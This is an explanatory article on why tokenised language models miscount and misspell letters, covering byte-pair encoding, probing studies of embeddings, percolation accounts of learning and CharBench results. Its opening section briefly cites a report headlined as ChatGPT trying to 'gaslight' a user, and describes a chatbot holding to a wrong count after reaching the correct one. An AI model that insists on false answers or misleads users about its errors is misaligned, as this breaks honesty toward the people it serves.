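# Why tokenised language models miscount and misspell letters, and how internal representations of words support generalisation

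## Tokens, letters and what the model receives

In the summer of 2024, "How many r's are in strawberry?" became a popular test of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The answer is three, but many models answered two. In one exchange that spread on the social network Mastodon, ChatGPT counted one r in "straw" and two in "berry", added them up to three, and then repeated that "strawberry" has only two. In *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?*, legoktm (2024) reported that GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, also first answered two. That September, a reader commenting on *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log (2024), reported the same answer from Google's Gemini.

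Leading models now get this exact question right. When the software vendor Opper put it to Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all four answered three. As late as December 2025, however, Dataconomy (2025) found that ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, still answered two, while six other products answered three. Models can still get similar questions wrong. Cambridge Mathematics notes that some count correctly in "strawberry" but fail when the questioner misspells the word. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, September 2026) describes a viral video in which ChatGPT's voice mode, running on an older model, miscounted the e's in "seventeen".

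The usual explanation for these counting and spelling errors is that language models do not receive letters. A separate program first cuts the text into chunks and replaces each chunk with a number, and the model works only with the numbers. Researchers dispute how much this explains, because models also learn a good deal about spelling from their training text.

### The parts of a language model

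Tokens are chunks of text produced by a program called the tokeniser. A token is often a whole word, but it can also be part of a word, a single letter or a punctuation mark. The vocabulary is the fixed list of all the tokens a model can read and write, each with its own number. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, puts the usual vocabulary size at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens.

What the model does with a sequence of tokens is predict the next one. It computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, the surrounding software picks a token according to those probabilities, and the process starts again with the longer sequence. Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, state this formally. If C stands for the tokens of the question and x₁ to xₙ for the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is a product of single predictions:

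p(x₁, …, xₙ | C) = P(x₁ | C) × P(x₂ | C, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | C, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A model generates its answer to the strawberry question the same way it generates any other text. After the question and an opening such as "The number of r's is", it assigns a probability to every token, including "2" and "3", and one of these tokens becomes the answer. The procedure does not require the model to go through the word letter by letter.

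A language model uses a token's number only to look up a row of numbers in a table, as *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025) explains. This row is the token's embedding. In a small research model from *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026), the table has about 100,000 rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and each row has 1,536 numbers. These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them, along with the rest of the model, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next in the training text.

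The embeddings then pass through 25 layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers at every position and computes a new list of the same length, partly by drawing on the lists at earlier positions (a step called attention). The list at one position after a layer is called a hidden state. Barolo gives the example of the word "bank", which enters the model with the same embedding in "I went to the river bank" and "I deposited money at the bank". By the last layer the two hidden states differ considerably, because one contains information from "river" and the other from "money". The model finally converts the hidden state at the last position into probabilities for the next token.

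Whatever a model computes about the r's in a token must come from the token's embedding or from what the layers add to it, because the letters are not part of the input.

### Byte-pair encoding by hand

Most current tokenisers are built using byte-pair encoding (BPE). It starts with single symbols, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a sample of text, merges that pair into a new symbol, and repeats. The four words "her", "berry", "ferry" and "err" are enough to show how it works.

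At the start, every letter is its own symbol. The pair e–r occurs four times, once in each word, while r–r occurs three times, r–y twice, and h–e, b–e and f–e once each. The algorithm therefore merges e and r first, then recounts the pairs with "er" as a single symbol.

| Step | Merge | her | berry | ferry | err |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | h · e · r | b · e · r · r · y | f · e · r · r · y | e · r · r |
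| 1 | e + r → er (4 times) | h · er | b · er · r · y | f · er · r · y | er · r |
| 2 | er + r → err (3 times) | h · er | b · err · y | f · err · y | err |
| 3 | err + y → erry (2 times) | h · er | b · erry | f · erry | err |

After the third merge, no pair occurs more than once, so the procedure can stop. The text has shrunk from 16 symbols to 7, and the vocabulary has grown from six letters to nine tokens.

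To encode new text, the tokeniser applies the same merges in the same order. If the vocabulary also held the letters s, t, a and w, "strawberry" would become s · t · r · a · w · b · erry. The first r is a token of its own, and the other two are inside "erry". If "erry" is number 9 in the vocabulary, that number doesn't indicate how many r's the token contains. The letter r occurs in four tokens (r, er, err and erry) whose numbers have no systematic relation to one another. Small changes in spelling can also move the token boundaries. Removing one r from "berry", for example, changes its tokens from b · erry to b · er · y.

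Real tokenisers run the same procedure at a much larger scale. They start from the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit in which computers store text, so they can encode any string. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, ended up with 50,257 tokens. The merges depend only on frequency, so token boundaries don't always fall where a linguist would put them, but they often do. For example, according to the documentation for *tiktoken*, OpenAI's published tokeniser library, BPE tends to split "encoding" into "encod" and "ing". When "ing" is a single token in many different words, a model can more easily learn what the ending does.

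### How tokenisers split "strawberry"

GPT-4's tokeniser splits the bare word "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", and legoktm gives the token numbers as 496, 675 and 15717. OpenAI has published the tokeniser as cl100k_base, so anyone can check this. driptanil ran it on the word and got the same pieces and numbers. The numbers differ between vocabularies. Analytics India Magazine quotes a Reddit user who lists 302, 1618 and 19772 without naming the tokeniser, which was probably GPT-4o's.

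These splits apply to the word on its own. In running text a space comes before the word, and tokenisers generally attach that space to the token that follows. In the documentation for Gemma, a family of open models from Google, "hello" is token 17534 without a leading space and token 25612 with one. For GPT-4o the space also changes the number of tokens, and "strawberry" with a leading space is a single token, number 101830. Someone who types the famous question in the ordinary way, without quotation marks, therefore gives GPT-4o one number for the whole word. Most explanations show a three-piece split, which the model receives only when the word starts a text or directly follows certain punctuation marks.

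Capital letters and punctuation create more variants. GPT-4 splits "strawberry" into "(str", "aw" and "berry" after an opening bracket, and into "Str", "aw" and "berry" when the S is a capital. Rabe and colleagues list about sixteen variants of "strawberry" and count 22 distinct tokens among them. The word "apple" has 11 entries in GPT-4's vocabulary. Each entry has its own embedding, so a model has to learn the same spelling many times. Tokenisers also split the same word differently. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) reports that "antidisestablishmentarianism" is nine tokens for Claude and five for Gemini or Grok.

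BPE tokenisation is reversible, so a program with the vocabulary list can turn 496, 675 and 15717 back into ten letters and count the r's correctly. The model cannot consult that list while it predicts. legoktm got the right answer from ChatGPT by asking it to write and run a short Python program, which handles the word as a string of characters. Typing the word as "s t r a w b e r r y" also worked, because it gives each letter its own token.

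### Why developers use tokens at all

Developers rarely avoid these complications by feeding the model single letters, because that takes much more computation. In an example from San Diego State University slides, GPT-4o's tokeniser turns a story of 20,479 characters into 4,836 tokens, or about 4.2 characters per token. By a common estimate, which Rabe and colleagues also use, training takes six operations per parameter per token (parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, here excluding the embedding table). For their model, which has 764 million such parameters, one training pass through the story would take about 22 trillion operations if the text is split into tokens and 94 trillion if it is split into single characters.

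That estimate leaves out attention, where the difference is greater. Since every position draws on all earlier ones, the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the length. The tokens form some 12 million pairs per layer and the letters 210 million, about 18 times as many. This matters a great deal for long documents but hardly at all for short texts. Rabe and colleagues put attention at about 3% of the computation in a small model reading 512 tokens at a time. Models can also take in only a limited number of positions at once. GPT-2's limit was 1,024, which is a few pages of text in tokens and less than one page in letters. Byte-level models, which read roughly one letter per position, therefore need more computation and fit less text within the same limit, unless their design reduces these disadvantages.

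Whole-word tokens would make sequences even shorter, but they can't represent words missing from the vocabulary. Xu and Ma point out that older systems replaced all such words with one "unknown" token and so lost their content. BPE is a compromise that keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones into pieces.

The number of characters in a token depends on the text. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), a set of tests of character-level tasks, the English inputs average 3.17 characters per token and random strings only 1.89, so the model receives random strings in pieces close to single letters. When a study compares performance on real words with performance on nonsense, the two therefore differ in tokenisation as well as in familiarity.

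### Reading and changing a model's internal values

A wrong count does not show whether the model lacked information about the letters or had it but failed to use it. To find out, researchers have to examine the model's embeddings and hidden states, which they do with two main methods.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from embeddings or hidden states. They might take the embeddings of several thousand tokens, label each one by whether the token contains an r, train the classifier on most of them and test it on the rest. Good test results show that a simple procedure can extract the information from the embeddings, but not that the model uses it. Poor results are also ambiguous, since a different classifier might have found what this one missed.

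In a causal intervention, researchers change some of the model's internal values as it runs and observe how the output changes. They might replace the hidden state at "berry" with one from another word and see whether the count of r's changes accordingly. If it does, the output depends on those values, which a probe cannot establish. But a crude change can also make the answer wrong just by producing hidden states that never arise in normal use. And if the answer stays the same, the values may still matter, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

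*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) studies what happens when a model receives ordinary text one letter per token. It reports that the model's hidden states come to represent the whole words. It also reports that this recovery is causally relevant to how well the model performs on such text.

### Four abilities

A model can "know the letters" of a word in several senses, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another. In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) separate information about which characters occur in a word from information about where they are, and note that most earlier work on embeddings had tested only occurrence and relative order.

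Letter composition is the set of letters a word contains, regardless of their order or how often each appears. For "strawberry", the set is a, b, e, r, s, t, w and y. "Stale", "steal" and "least" have the same composition, and so do "late" and "latte". A probe that detects whether a token contains an r tests only composition.

A word's spelling is its letters in order, including repeats. It distinguishes "stale" from "steal" and "late" from "latte". A model shows a word's spelling most directly by spelling it out, writing one letter at a time.

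Locating a letter means matching it to a numbered position, in either direction. Rabe and colleagues ask for the third letter of "banana", while Uzan and Pinter ask for the position of the first "e" in "cheese". Someone can spell a word correctly and still not know the answer, because each letter can prompt the next without any count of positions. Tokens add another difficulty. GPT-4 splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", so the first "r" of "berry" is the third letter of its token but the eighth letter of the word. To convert one position into the other, a model also needs the lengths of "str" and "aw".

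Counting means finding how often a letter occurs. Composition is not enough for this, since it does not distinguish one r from three. If a model replies "3" when asked how many r's are in "strawberry", we can't tell from the reply how it got the answer. It could have spelled the word out and kept a tally, added up stored counts for each token (one for "str", none for "aw", two for "berry"), or memorised the answer to a question that now appears all over the internet.

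## How models learn spelling without seeing letters

### The relabelling argument

A language model has no access to the tokeniser's list of tokens and their numbers, which limits how it can learn to spell. Suppose an engineer swaps the numbers for "berry" (15717) and "table" in GPT-4's list but leaves the integers in the training text unchanged. Training from the same random starting values would then produce the same parameters as before.

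So a model can learn a token's letters only from the order of the numbers in its training text, and it spells correctly only to the extent that this order reflects real spelling. If a web page spells out "berry", for example, number 15717 occurs close to the numbers for b, e, r, r and y, and the model can learn to associate them. If the tokeniser's entries for "berry" and "table" were swapped but the training numbers stayed the same, the model would learn the same association, and the tokeniser would print it as the false statement that "table" has the letters b, e, r, r and y.

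A model also represents letters as numbers, so to spell "berry" it must produce the five numbers for its letters from the single number for the word. *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024) compares teaching a token-based model to spell using the vocabulary's own letter tokens with teaching it to spell using an unrelated token for each letter. The model did better on held-out words with the letter tokens, which suggests that it had already linked words to letters during its original training.

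Extra training on spelling has the same limit. Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022), in *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*, trained Google's T5 models to spell a list of words and then tested them on other words. When they adjusted only the part of the model that writes the answer, the largest version (11 billion parameters) spelled 66% of the most common English words and 65% of the rarest. Adjusting the whole model raised accuracy on the rare words to 90%, but on the common words only to 68%. The common words improved less because 87% of them are single tokens for T5. If such a word is missing from the training list, so is its token, and the list contains no direct evidence about its letters. Rare words consist of several tokens, many of which also occur in words on the list.

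### Traces of spelling in ordinary text

Large models spell well, so ordinary text must contain many traces of how words are spelled. Liu and colleagues gave PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, just 20 examples in its prompt, and it correctly spelled about 99% or more of English words at every level of word frequency. They called this the "spelling miracle". PaLM, whose training text was mostly English, was less accurate in some other languages, spelling 63% of words correctly in Thai.

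*What do tokens know about their characters* (Kaushal and Mahowald, 2022) did not identify the sources of models' knowledge of spelling, but it lists some candidates: pronunciation guides in dictionaries, alphabetical lists, typing errors, and words written with dashes or spaces between the letters. Word structure can also help. The paper reports that 85% of English adverbs contain a y, compared with about 12% of all words, so a model that has learned that a token is an adverb can guess that it contains a y. The paper also mentions weaker links between sound and meaning, such as the many English words for movement that start with "fl" (flap, fly, flutter).

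The different ways a word is split into tokens also give a model evidence about its spelling. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, receives "dictionary" as one token after a space but as "d" and "ictionary" without one. The plural becomes "d", "iction" and "aries", or " diction" and "aries" after a space, and the misspelling "dicionary" becomes "d", "icion" and "ary". Kaushal and Mahowald searched a sixth of GPT-J's training text for 466 common long words and found an average of 213 tokenisations per word. Capital letters produce about six of these, and most of the rest come from misspellings and other variants.

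All these sequences appear in similar contexts, so a model predicts text better if it treats them as the same word. It could learn each equivalence separately, but learning the letters of each token is a more general solution because it also lets the model handle splits it hasn't seen. The many variants of a word that Rabe and colleagues list are a burden, but they also provide some of the evidence from which a model learns spelling.

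To test this idea, Kaushal and Mahowald trained simple embeddings on 1.1 billion characters of text using CBOW, an older method that predicts a token from its neighbours. They split a fraction of the words at random, so that "schematics" might become "schema" and "tics" instead of its usual pieces. They then trained probes to detect letters in the embeddings. Guessing would score about 50. The probes scored 63.2 with the standard tokenisation and 66.0 with 5% of words split at random. The score fell to 62.3 when 50% were split, probably because each token occurred too rarely in such a small corpus. The gain at 5% is modest, but it recurred across repeated runs, and only the tokenisation had changed.

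The errors models make also fit the idea that they rely on indirect evidence. Image generators that use T5 to process their prompts sometimes draw "fighted" when asked for "fought". Liu and colleagues tested 23 irregular verbs and found a wrong "-ed" ending in 11% of the images, while generators that process the prompt letter by letter never made this mistake. The T5-based generators also produced misspellings that sound right, such as "accomidate" for "accommodate", which is consistent with learning spelling partly from pronunciation guides.

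### Reading letters from embeddings

The first direct evidence that models store spelling came from probes. Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, built a small language model that receives only a token's embedding and writes out the token letter by letter. They trained it on 32,000 tokens from the probed model's vocabulary, keeping the embeddings fixed, and tested it on 1,000 others. An answer counted as correct only if every letter was right.

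The probe spelled 31.8% of the held-out tokens from the embeddings of RoBERTa-Large and 32.9% from those of GPT-2 Medium, two English models of about 350 million parameters. It spelled 40.9% from the embeddings of AraBERT, an Arabic model of similar size. It could not spell any tokens from random embeddings, so it was not just guessing common letter sequences.

Some of this success came from training on related words. A probe trained on "dog" can spell "dogs" if the two embeddings are similar. Itzhak and Levy therefore removed from the training set the 20 tokens most similar to each test token, as well as other forms of the same word. The scores fell to 17.7% for RoBERTa-Large, 16.5% for GPT-2 and 19.5% for AraBERT. The embeddings thus contain information about spelling, but exact spelling is much harder to recover when the probe hasn't been trained on similar words.

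They also taught the embeddings of a new RoBERTa-Large to spell before training the model, so well that a fresh probe could recover the spelling of 93.5% of held-out tokens. Within 1,000 training steps, the model predicted held-out text almost exactly as well as one that had started from random embeddings. They suggest that a model quickly learns whatever spelling it needs to predict text. It may also need very little, because few predictions in ordinary text depend on the exact letters of a token. In either case, learning complete spellings would do little to improve a model's predictions on most of its training text.

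Kaushal and Mahowald asked the easier question of whether a token contains a given letter. They trained a separate probe for each of the 26 letters, using equal numbers of tokens with and without that letter, and never split forms of the same word between the training and test data. They measured success by F1, a score that penalises both missed letters and wrongly reported ones. In their main table, the average F1 across all letters is 93.7 for GPT-J, 84.3 for GPT-2 and about 50 for random embeddings.

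Those averages are probably wrong. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, compared the table with a chart in the same paper and concluded that the scores are for the letter z alone. The text of that paper supports their conclusion, giving scores of 83 to 86 for the vowels u, a, o and e, and "over 93" for the easiest letters, j, w, x, q and z. An average of 93.7 over the whole alphabet is hard to reconcile with those scores. When Sato and Sasano repeated the test without controls for token length, they measured an accuracy of 88.0% for GPT-J and 79.4% for GPT-2.

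The error does not overturn the main finding, since even the hardest letters score far above chance. Kaushal and Mahowald also tested some possible sources of the letter information. If it came mainly from alphabetical lists, the first letter of a token should be much easier to detect than the second, but it was only slightly easier. If it came mainly from common words that people sometimes spell out, common tokens should score higher, and they did not. Probes that received only grammatical information about a token, such as its part of speech, reached 61.2 at best. They did better on letters common in endings, like s and y. Grammar therefore accounts for some of the letter information, but far from all of it.

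These probes examine only the embeddings, but *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) reports that much of the information a model uses to spell comes from its later layers.

### Separating the sources

A probe can also succeed by using a token's length rather than its letters. A ten-letter token is more likely to contain an e than a three-letter one, and embeddings reflect length indirectly because short words tend to be common function words such as "the" and "of". To remove this shortcut, Sato and Sasano matched the length distributions of tokens with and without each letter. This lowered accuracy by about four percentage points, from 88.0% to 84.0% for GPT-J and from 79.4% to 75.5% for GPT-2, compared with 50% for guessing.

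To find out where the remaining information comes from, the researchers trained small models so they could change the text and the tokeniser. Most of the experiments used nanoGPT, a 12-layer model, trained on about 13 billion tokens of web text. With ordinary English and BPE, its embeddings gave an accuracy of 66.7%. The researchers then altered the text in two ways. In one version, they replaced each vocabulary item with a fixed random string, so "she" might become "wij" everywhere. In the other, they replaced every letter at random, so "she" came out differently each time. They trained models on each version, once with BPE and once with whole words as tokens.

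| Training text | BPE tokens | Whole-word tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| Fixed random string for each vocabulary item | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| Every letter replaced at random | 58.2% | 50.0% |

The whole-word model with fixed random strings is the closest anyone has come to directly testing the relabelling argument. Because every word is one token, replacing the words with random strings changes which string each number stands for but leaves the sequence of numbers essentially unchanged. This is the exchange of "berry" and "table" applied to the whole vocabulary. With the random strings, the probe's accuracy is exactly chance, as the argument predicts. With the real strings it is 61.2%, and the 11.2-point difference measures how closely English spelling is related to the way people use words.

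The 58.2% for random letters with BPE is the surprising result in the table. Random letters have no grammar, meaning or spelling rules, so the tokeniser itself must be creating patterns that the model can learn from. The four-word example in the previous section shows how. Its tokeniser merges e and r wherever they meet inside a word, so the token "r" never directly follows the token "e", even in random text. A model given only token numbers can learn that one never follows another, and which pairs never occur depends on the letters in the tokens.

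Sato and Sasano isolated this effect with a tokeniser whose vocabulary contains every string of one to three lowercase letters, with and without a leading space, or 36,556 tokens in total. They set the order of the merges themselves, so it could not reflect any text. On random letters, the probe's accuracy was 62.4%. They then replaced each token in the same data with a random one of the same length, which kept the spaces but destroyed the patterns left by the merges. Accuracy dropped to 50.1%.

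The effect was strongest for letters next to a boundary between two tokens of the same word. In tokens from the middle or end of a word, the probe found the first letter with 73.8% accuracy, the second with 61.2% and the third with 72.5%. In tokens at the start of a word, accuracy was at chance (49.8%) for the first letter and reached 90.6% for the third. One would expect this pattern if the information comes from merges, since they do not cross the space between words.

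English spelling is another source of information about letters, because one piece of a word limits which letters can come next. For example, "ck" almost never starts a word, and "tch" usually follows a short vowel. To measure this effect, Sato and Sasano trained on ordinary English this time, using a tokeniser that cuts words into groups of three letters, so "enterprise" becomes "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". Accuracy was 50.1% for groups at the start of a word and 80.3% for later groups. They attribute the difference to spelling rules, because only the later groups have an earlier part of the same word before them.

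The low figure for word beginnings is puzzling, however. Spelling rules should help there too. For example, u nearly always follows q, so the second group of a word should provide some evidence about the last letter of the first. Meaning and grammar should also help with short words. The experiment shows that the inside of a word provides strong evidence about letters, but the 30-point gap may not measure the effect of spelling rules alone.

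Two further tests used whole-word tokens, for which the baseline accuracy is 61.2%. Removing grammatical endings such as "-s" and "-ed" from the training text lowered accuracy to 58.2%, and also removing endings such as "-ly" and "-ful" lowered it to 57.3%. In the other test, the researchers ensured that the probe's training and test words did not share the letter before the target letter, which separates groups like "slip", "slide" and "slope". This also lowered accuracy to 57.3%. Removing each cue lowered accuracy by three or four percentage points, and no single cue accounts for most of the letter information.

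The results come from small models and English text. Sato and Sasano also could not rule out that explicit word lists in the training data contributed, which matters for larger models because they can learn more from such rare material. In *Beyond the Spelling Miracle*, Ciaccio, Sartor and colleagues (2025) tested whether Pythia, a family of open models, could tell if a string of one to six letters occurs at a given place in a word. They taught the models the format with examples from only 200 words and left out questions that a model could answer just by matching tokens. The overall F1 score rose from 0.62 for the model with 70 million parameters to 0.83 for the one with a billion.

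In simple words, the largest Pythia model scored 0.97 on the first letter but only 0.77 on single letters in the middle. The high first-letter score is unlikely to come from merges, which gave no information about a word's first letter in the experiment with random text. Alphabetical lists are a more plausible source. The models also recognised meaningful parts of words better than arbitrary strings. In words with a prefix or suffix, the largest model scored 0.91 on roots and 0.76 on other strings from the middle of the word.

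### The late onset of letter skills

Using a letter takes much more than detecting it. In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025) studied when models learn to manipulate the letters of their tokens. They designed 19 tasks, none of which requires counting. Seven involve whole words, such as reversing their order, and 12 involve letters, such as removing every r from "Strawberries are red" to give "Stawbeies ae ed". Some tasks give the model whole words and require an answer in single letters, and others do the reverse.

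The training data were artificial sentences of 16 "words", each a random string of 4, 6 or 8 letters that formed a single token. Vocabularies ranged from 256 to 32,768 words. Any altered word appeared as single letters. This design removes all the traces that Sato and Sasano measured, because random strings have no meaning, endings or spelling rules, and the tokeniser performs no merges. The model can learn which letters a token contains only from the tasks, which pair words with their letters.

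Cosma and colleagues trained their standard model, which had 8 layers and 10 million parameters, for 750,000 steps. Its accuracy on letter tasks stayed near zero for a long time and then rose quickly. They defined the onset of a skill as the step at which accuracy passed 0.5%. The onset came later with larger vocabularies and with longer tokens. Vocabulary size mattered much less for tasks on whole words.

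Cosma and colleagues' scoring probably makes the rise look more sudden than the learning behind it. An answer counts only if the entire sentence is right. If a task changes all 16 words and errors are independent, a model that gets half of the words right will get a whole sentence right about once in 65,000 attempts. It needs to get about 72% of words right to pass the 0.5% threshold, and at 95% it gets 44% of sentences right. Cosma and colleagues acknowledge that exact scoring affects the curves, but cite earlier work in which more lenient measures changed direction at the same points. In Sato and Sasano's experiments, which test one letter at a time, the information builds up gradually, with nanoGPT rising from 61.4% at the first checkpoint to 66.7% at the last. Steady growth in knowledge of letters can therefore produce a late jump in tasks that need many letters at once.

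Cosma and colleagues then added a small module that gives the model the letters directly. A single extra layer reads the letters of each token and their positions within it. When processing a token, every layer of the main model can use only the letters of that token and earlier ones. The model still reads and writes ordinary tokens. The module has about a million parameters, and making it much narrower hardly changed the results. When the researchers connected it to only one layer of the main model, a middle layer worked best.

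The table shows when letter skills began for words of four letters, with and without the module.

| Vocabulary | Parameters in the main model | Onset without the module (steps) | Onset with the module (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 10 million | not within 750,000 | 77,000 |
| 8,192 | 45 million | 180,000 | 53,000 |
| 8,192 | 150 million | 81,000 | 20,000 |
| 16,384 | 10 million | not within 750,000 | 110,000 |
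| 16,384 | 45 million | 260,000 | 53,000 |
| 16,384 | 150 million | 110,000 | 45,000 |

With the smaller vocabulary, a model of 10 million parameters with the module learns about as fast as one of 150 million without it. Cosma and colleagues conclude that the module makes the onset independent of vocabulary size. The table supports this only in part. The onset comes much earlier with the module than without it in every case, but it still changes with vocabulary size, from 77,000 to 110,000 steps in the smallest model and from 20,000 to 45,000 in the largest.

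They also trained the 10-million-parameter model on the same tasks with sentences from Wikipedia, using the tokenisers of GPT-2 and of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The model failed to learn the letter tasks at all without the module, but made clear progress with it. PaLM's near-perfect spelling shows that this result does not carry over to models thousands of times larger.

### The percolation account

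To explain the delay, Cosma and colleagues use a theory from *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024). Percolation is the study of how scattered links join up into one large network. Lubana and colleagues trained models on an artificial language in which entities, such as "man" or "lawyer", have properties, such as "tall" or "walks". Each pair of an entity and a property in the training text is a link. At first the links form many small clusters. Once there are enough links, most of the clusters merge into one.

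For |E| entities and |K| properties, this happens at around √(|E|·|K|) links. With 100 entities and 400 properties, for example, it takes about 200 of the 40,000 possible links. Beyond that point, a model can infer links that were not in its training data. If men and lawyers share several properties and men walk, lawyers probably walk too. As the theory predicts, the point at which models began to generalise scaled with the square root of the number of properties.

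Cosma and colleagues treat tokens as the entities and letters as their properties. With |V| tokens of k letters each, they predict that the onset should be proportional to

√(|V|·k)

When they divide the training steps by this quantity, the curves for different vocabularies rise at about the same point. Doubling the vocabulary should therefore delay the onset by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. The factors in the table for models without the module are close to this, at 1.44 for the model with 45 million parameters and 1.36 for the one with 150 million.

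The formula fits better than the explanation behind it, because in the original theory |K| is the number of different properties in the whole language, whereas k is the number of letters in one token. Longer tokens do not add letters to the alphabet. This mismatch can be fixed by counting each letter in each position as a separate property, so that "r in third place" differs from "r in fourth place". The number of properties is then the alphabet size times k, and the formula keeps its form.

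A more serious problem is that percolation explains how a model infers pairs it has not seen, but random strings do not allow such inferences. Knowing that two tokens both contain an r does not help predict whether they also share a t, so the model has to learn each token's letters separately. Lubana and colleagues also found that the square-root relationship did not hold when models had to put scrambled sentences back in order. In that task, the onset grew with the number of properties to the power of 1.5, which they could not explain. Like the letter tasks, unscrambling sentences requires a procedure as well as facts. The formula therefore describes how the onset changed in these experiments, but the evidence does not show that tokens and letters form the kind of network the theory requires.

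### How much context reveals about spelling

Cosma and colleagues also offer a more general reason why letter skills come late. People rarely mention the letters of the words they write, so, they argue, the context of a word contains almost no information about its spelling. They express this as mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If X is the context and C the sequence of letters, then

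I(X; C) = H(C) − H(C | X)

where H(C) is the uncertainty about the letters before seeing the context and H(C | X) the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Their claim is that this quantity is close to zero in ordinary text.

It is not, and their own assumptions show why. They state that the spelling C and the word W determine each other: each spelling belongs to one word and each word has one spelling. In that case, any uncertainty about the word is exactly the same as the uncertainty about its spelling, both before and after seeing the context. It follows that

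I(X; C) = I(X; W)

so the context reveals as much about the spelling as it does about the word. Suppose a language has 8,192 equally likely words, which is 13 bits of uncertainty, and a context leaves eight equally likely candidates, or 3 bits. The context has supplied 10 bits about the word. The eight candidates have eight spellings, so it has also supplied 10 bits about the spelling. Language models work because context reveals a great deal about the next word, and a reader who can spell could write down the letters of each likely candidate.

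The quantity really is zero in their artificial sentences, but for a different reason. They drew the words at random, so the other words in a sentence give no information about a word or its spelling.

Unlike a human reader, a language model lacks the table that links numbers to letters, so it matters how much information the training text contains about that table. For a learner who has not seen the table, this can be expressed as the mutual information I(D; S), where D is the whole training text as a sequence of integers and S is the spelling of a particular token. When Sato and Sasano assigned random strings to whole words, D contained no information about S, and their probe performed at chance. In real English, endings, typing errors, varying splits and spelled-out words make I(D; S) greater than zero, but it is probably small for many tokens.

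In this form, the central idea of Cosma and colleagues still holds. Writers seldom state how a word is spelled, just as they seldom state that grass is green, so ordinary text contains little evidence linking a token's number to its letters. Larger vocabularies and longer tokens give a model more to learn, and their experiments show that letter skills then develop later. The module's success is also consistent with this explanation, since the module directly supplies the link between tokens and their letters.

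The artificial data contained ample evidence about letters, so their experiments do not show that scarce evidence causes the delay. At 64 sentences per step, each of the 8,192 words appeared more than 90,000 times during training, and well over half of the tasks involved letters. The model with 10 million parameters still did not learn them, while the one with 150 million began to do so after 81,000 steps on the same kind of data. Model size therefore affects how quickly a model learns to use letters, even when evidence about them is plentiful.

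## Which letter tasks fail, and how far tokenisation explains it

### The missing premise

Language models receive token numbers instead of letters, and this is the usual explanation for why they give wrong answers to questions such as "How many r's are in strawberry?" The explanation holds only if a model has no other way to get the letters. That is doubtful, because probes can detect letters in embeddings and PaLM spelled about 99% of English words correctly.

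A model can also spell a word correctly and still miscount its letters. In the video that Landymore describes, ChatGPT's voice mode spelled "seventeen" correctly but counted three e's instead of four.

"Tokenisation explains the error" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the model would have answered correctly if it had received letters, or that the way a tokeniser splits a word predicts whether the model gets that word right. Much of the dispute comes from testing the second claim and drawing conclusions about the first.

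### Counting and locating letters in CharBench

The largest test of the second claim is CharBench. Uzan and Pinter sampled 175,000 strings from a public text collection, spread evenly over lengths from 4 to 10 characters, and asked four kinds of question:

- how often a letter occurs ("s" in "mississippi": 4)
- how many different letters a string has ("balloon": 5)
- where a letter first occurs ("e" in "cheese": 2, counting from 0)
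- where a letter last occurs ("n" in "cinnamon": 7)

The prompt instructed the models to reply with only a number, so they could not spell the word out first. All seven models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are out of date.

| Model | Count a letter | Count different letters | Find first | Find last | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5% | 65.5% | 64.7% | 63.1% | 70.7% |
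| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.5% | 57.3% | 57.9% | 38.7% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.2% | 44.8% | 54.2% | 41.0% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.5% | 47.3% | 42.9% | 27.1% | 50.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.1% | 52.1% | 29.0% | 20.7% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.9% | 43.1% | 34.1% | 20.7% | 40.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 71.7% | 30.6% | 20.8% | 15.9% | 34.7% |
| Average | 77.3% | 48.0% | 43.6% | 32.4% | 50.3% |

Asking how many r's are in "strawberry" is an example of the easiest of the four tasks. Locating letters was much harder, especially finding a letter's last occurrence. Some of the answers that were off by one place may have come from counting positions from zero.

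Uzan and Pinter then measured how strongly different properties of a word correlate with correct answers. Correlation coefficients run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. A negative value here means that accuracy falls as the property increases. The table gives the value for GPT-4o, with the average for all seven models in brackets.

| Task | Word length | Correct answer (count or position) | Number of tokens | Length of the token with the letter |
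|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | −0.10 (−0.21) | −0.34 (−0.31) | 0.01 (−0.05) | not applicable |
| Count different letters | −0.30 (−0.38) | −0.10 (−0.23) | −0.11 (−0.14) | not applicable |
| Find first | −0.14 (−0.19) | −0.17 (−0.31) | 0.06 (0.00) | −0.25 (−0.23) |
| Find last | −0.18 (−0.19) | −0.13 (0.07) | 0.02 (−0.04) | −0.26 (−0.15) |

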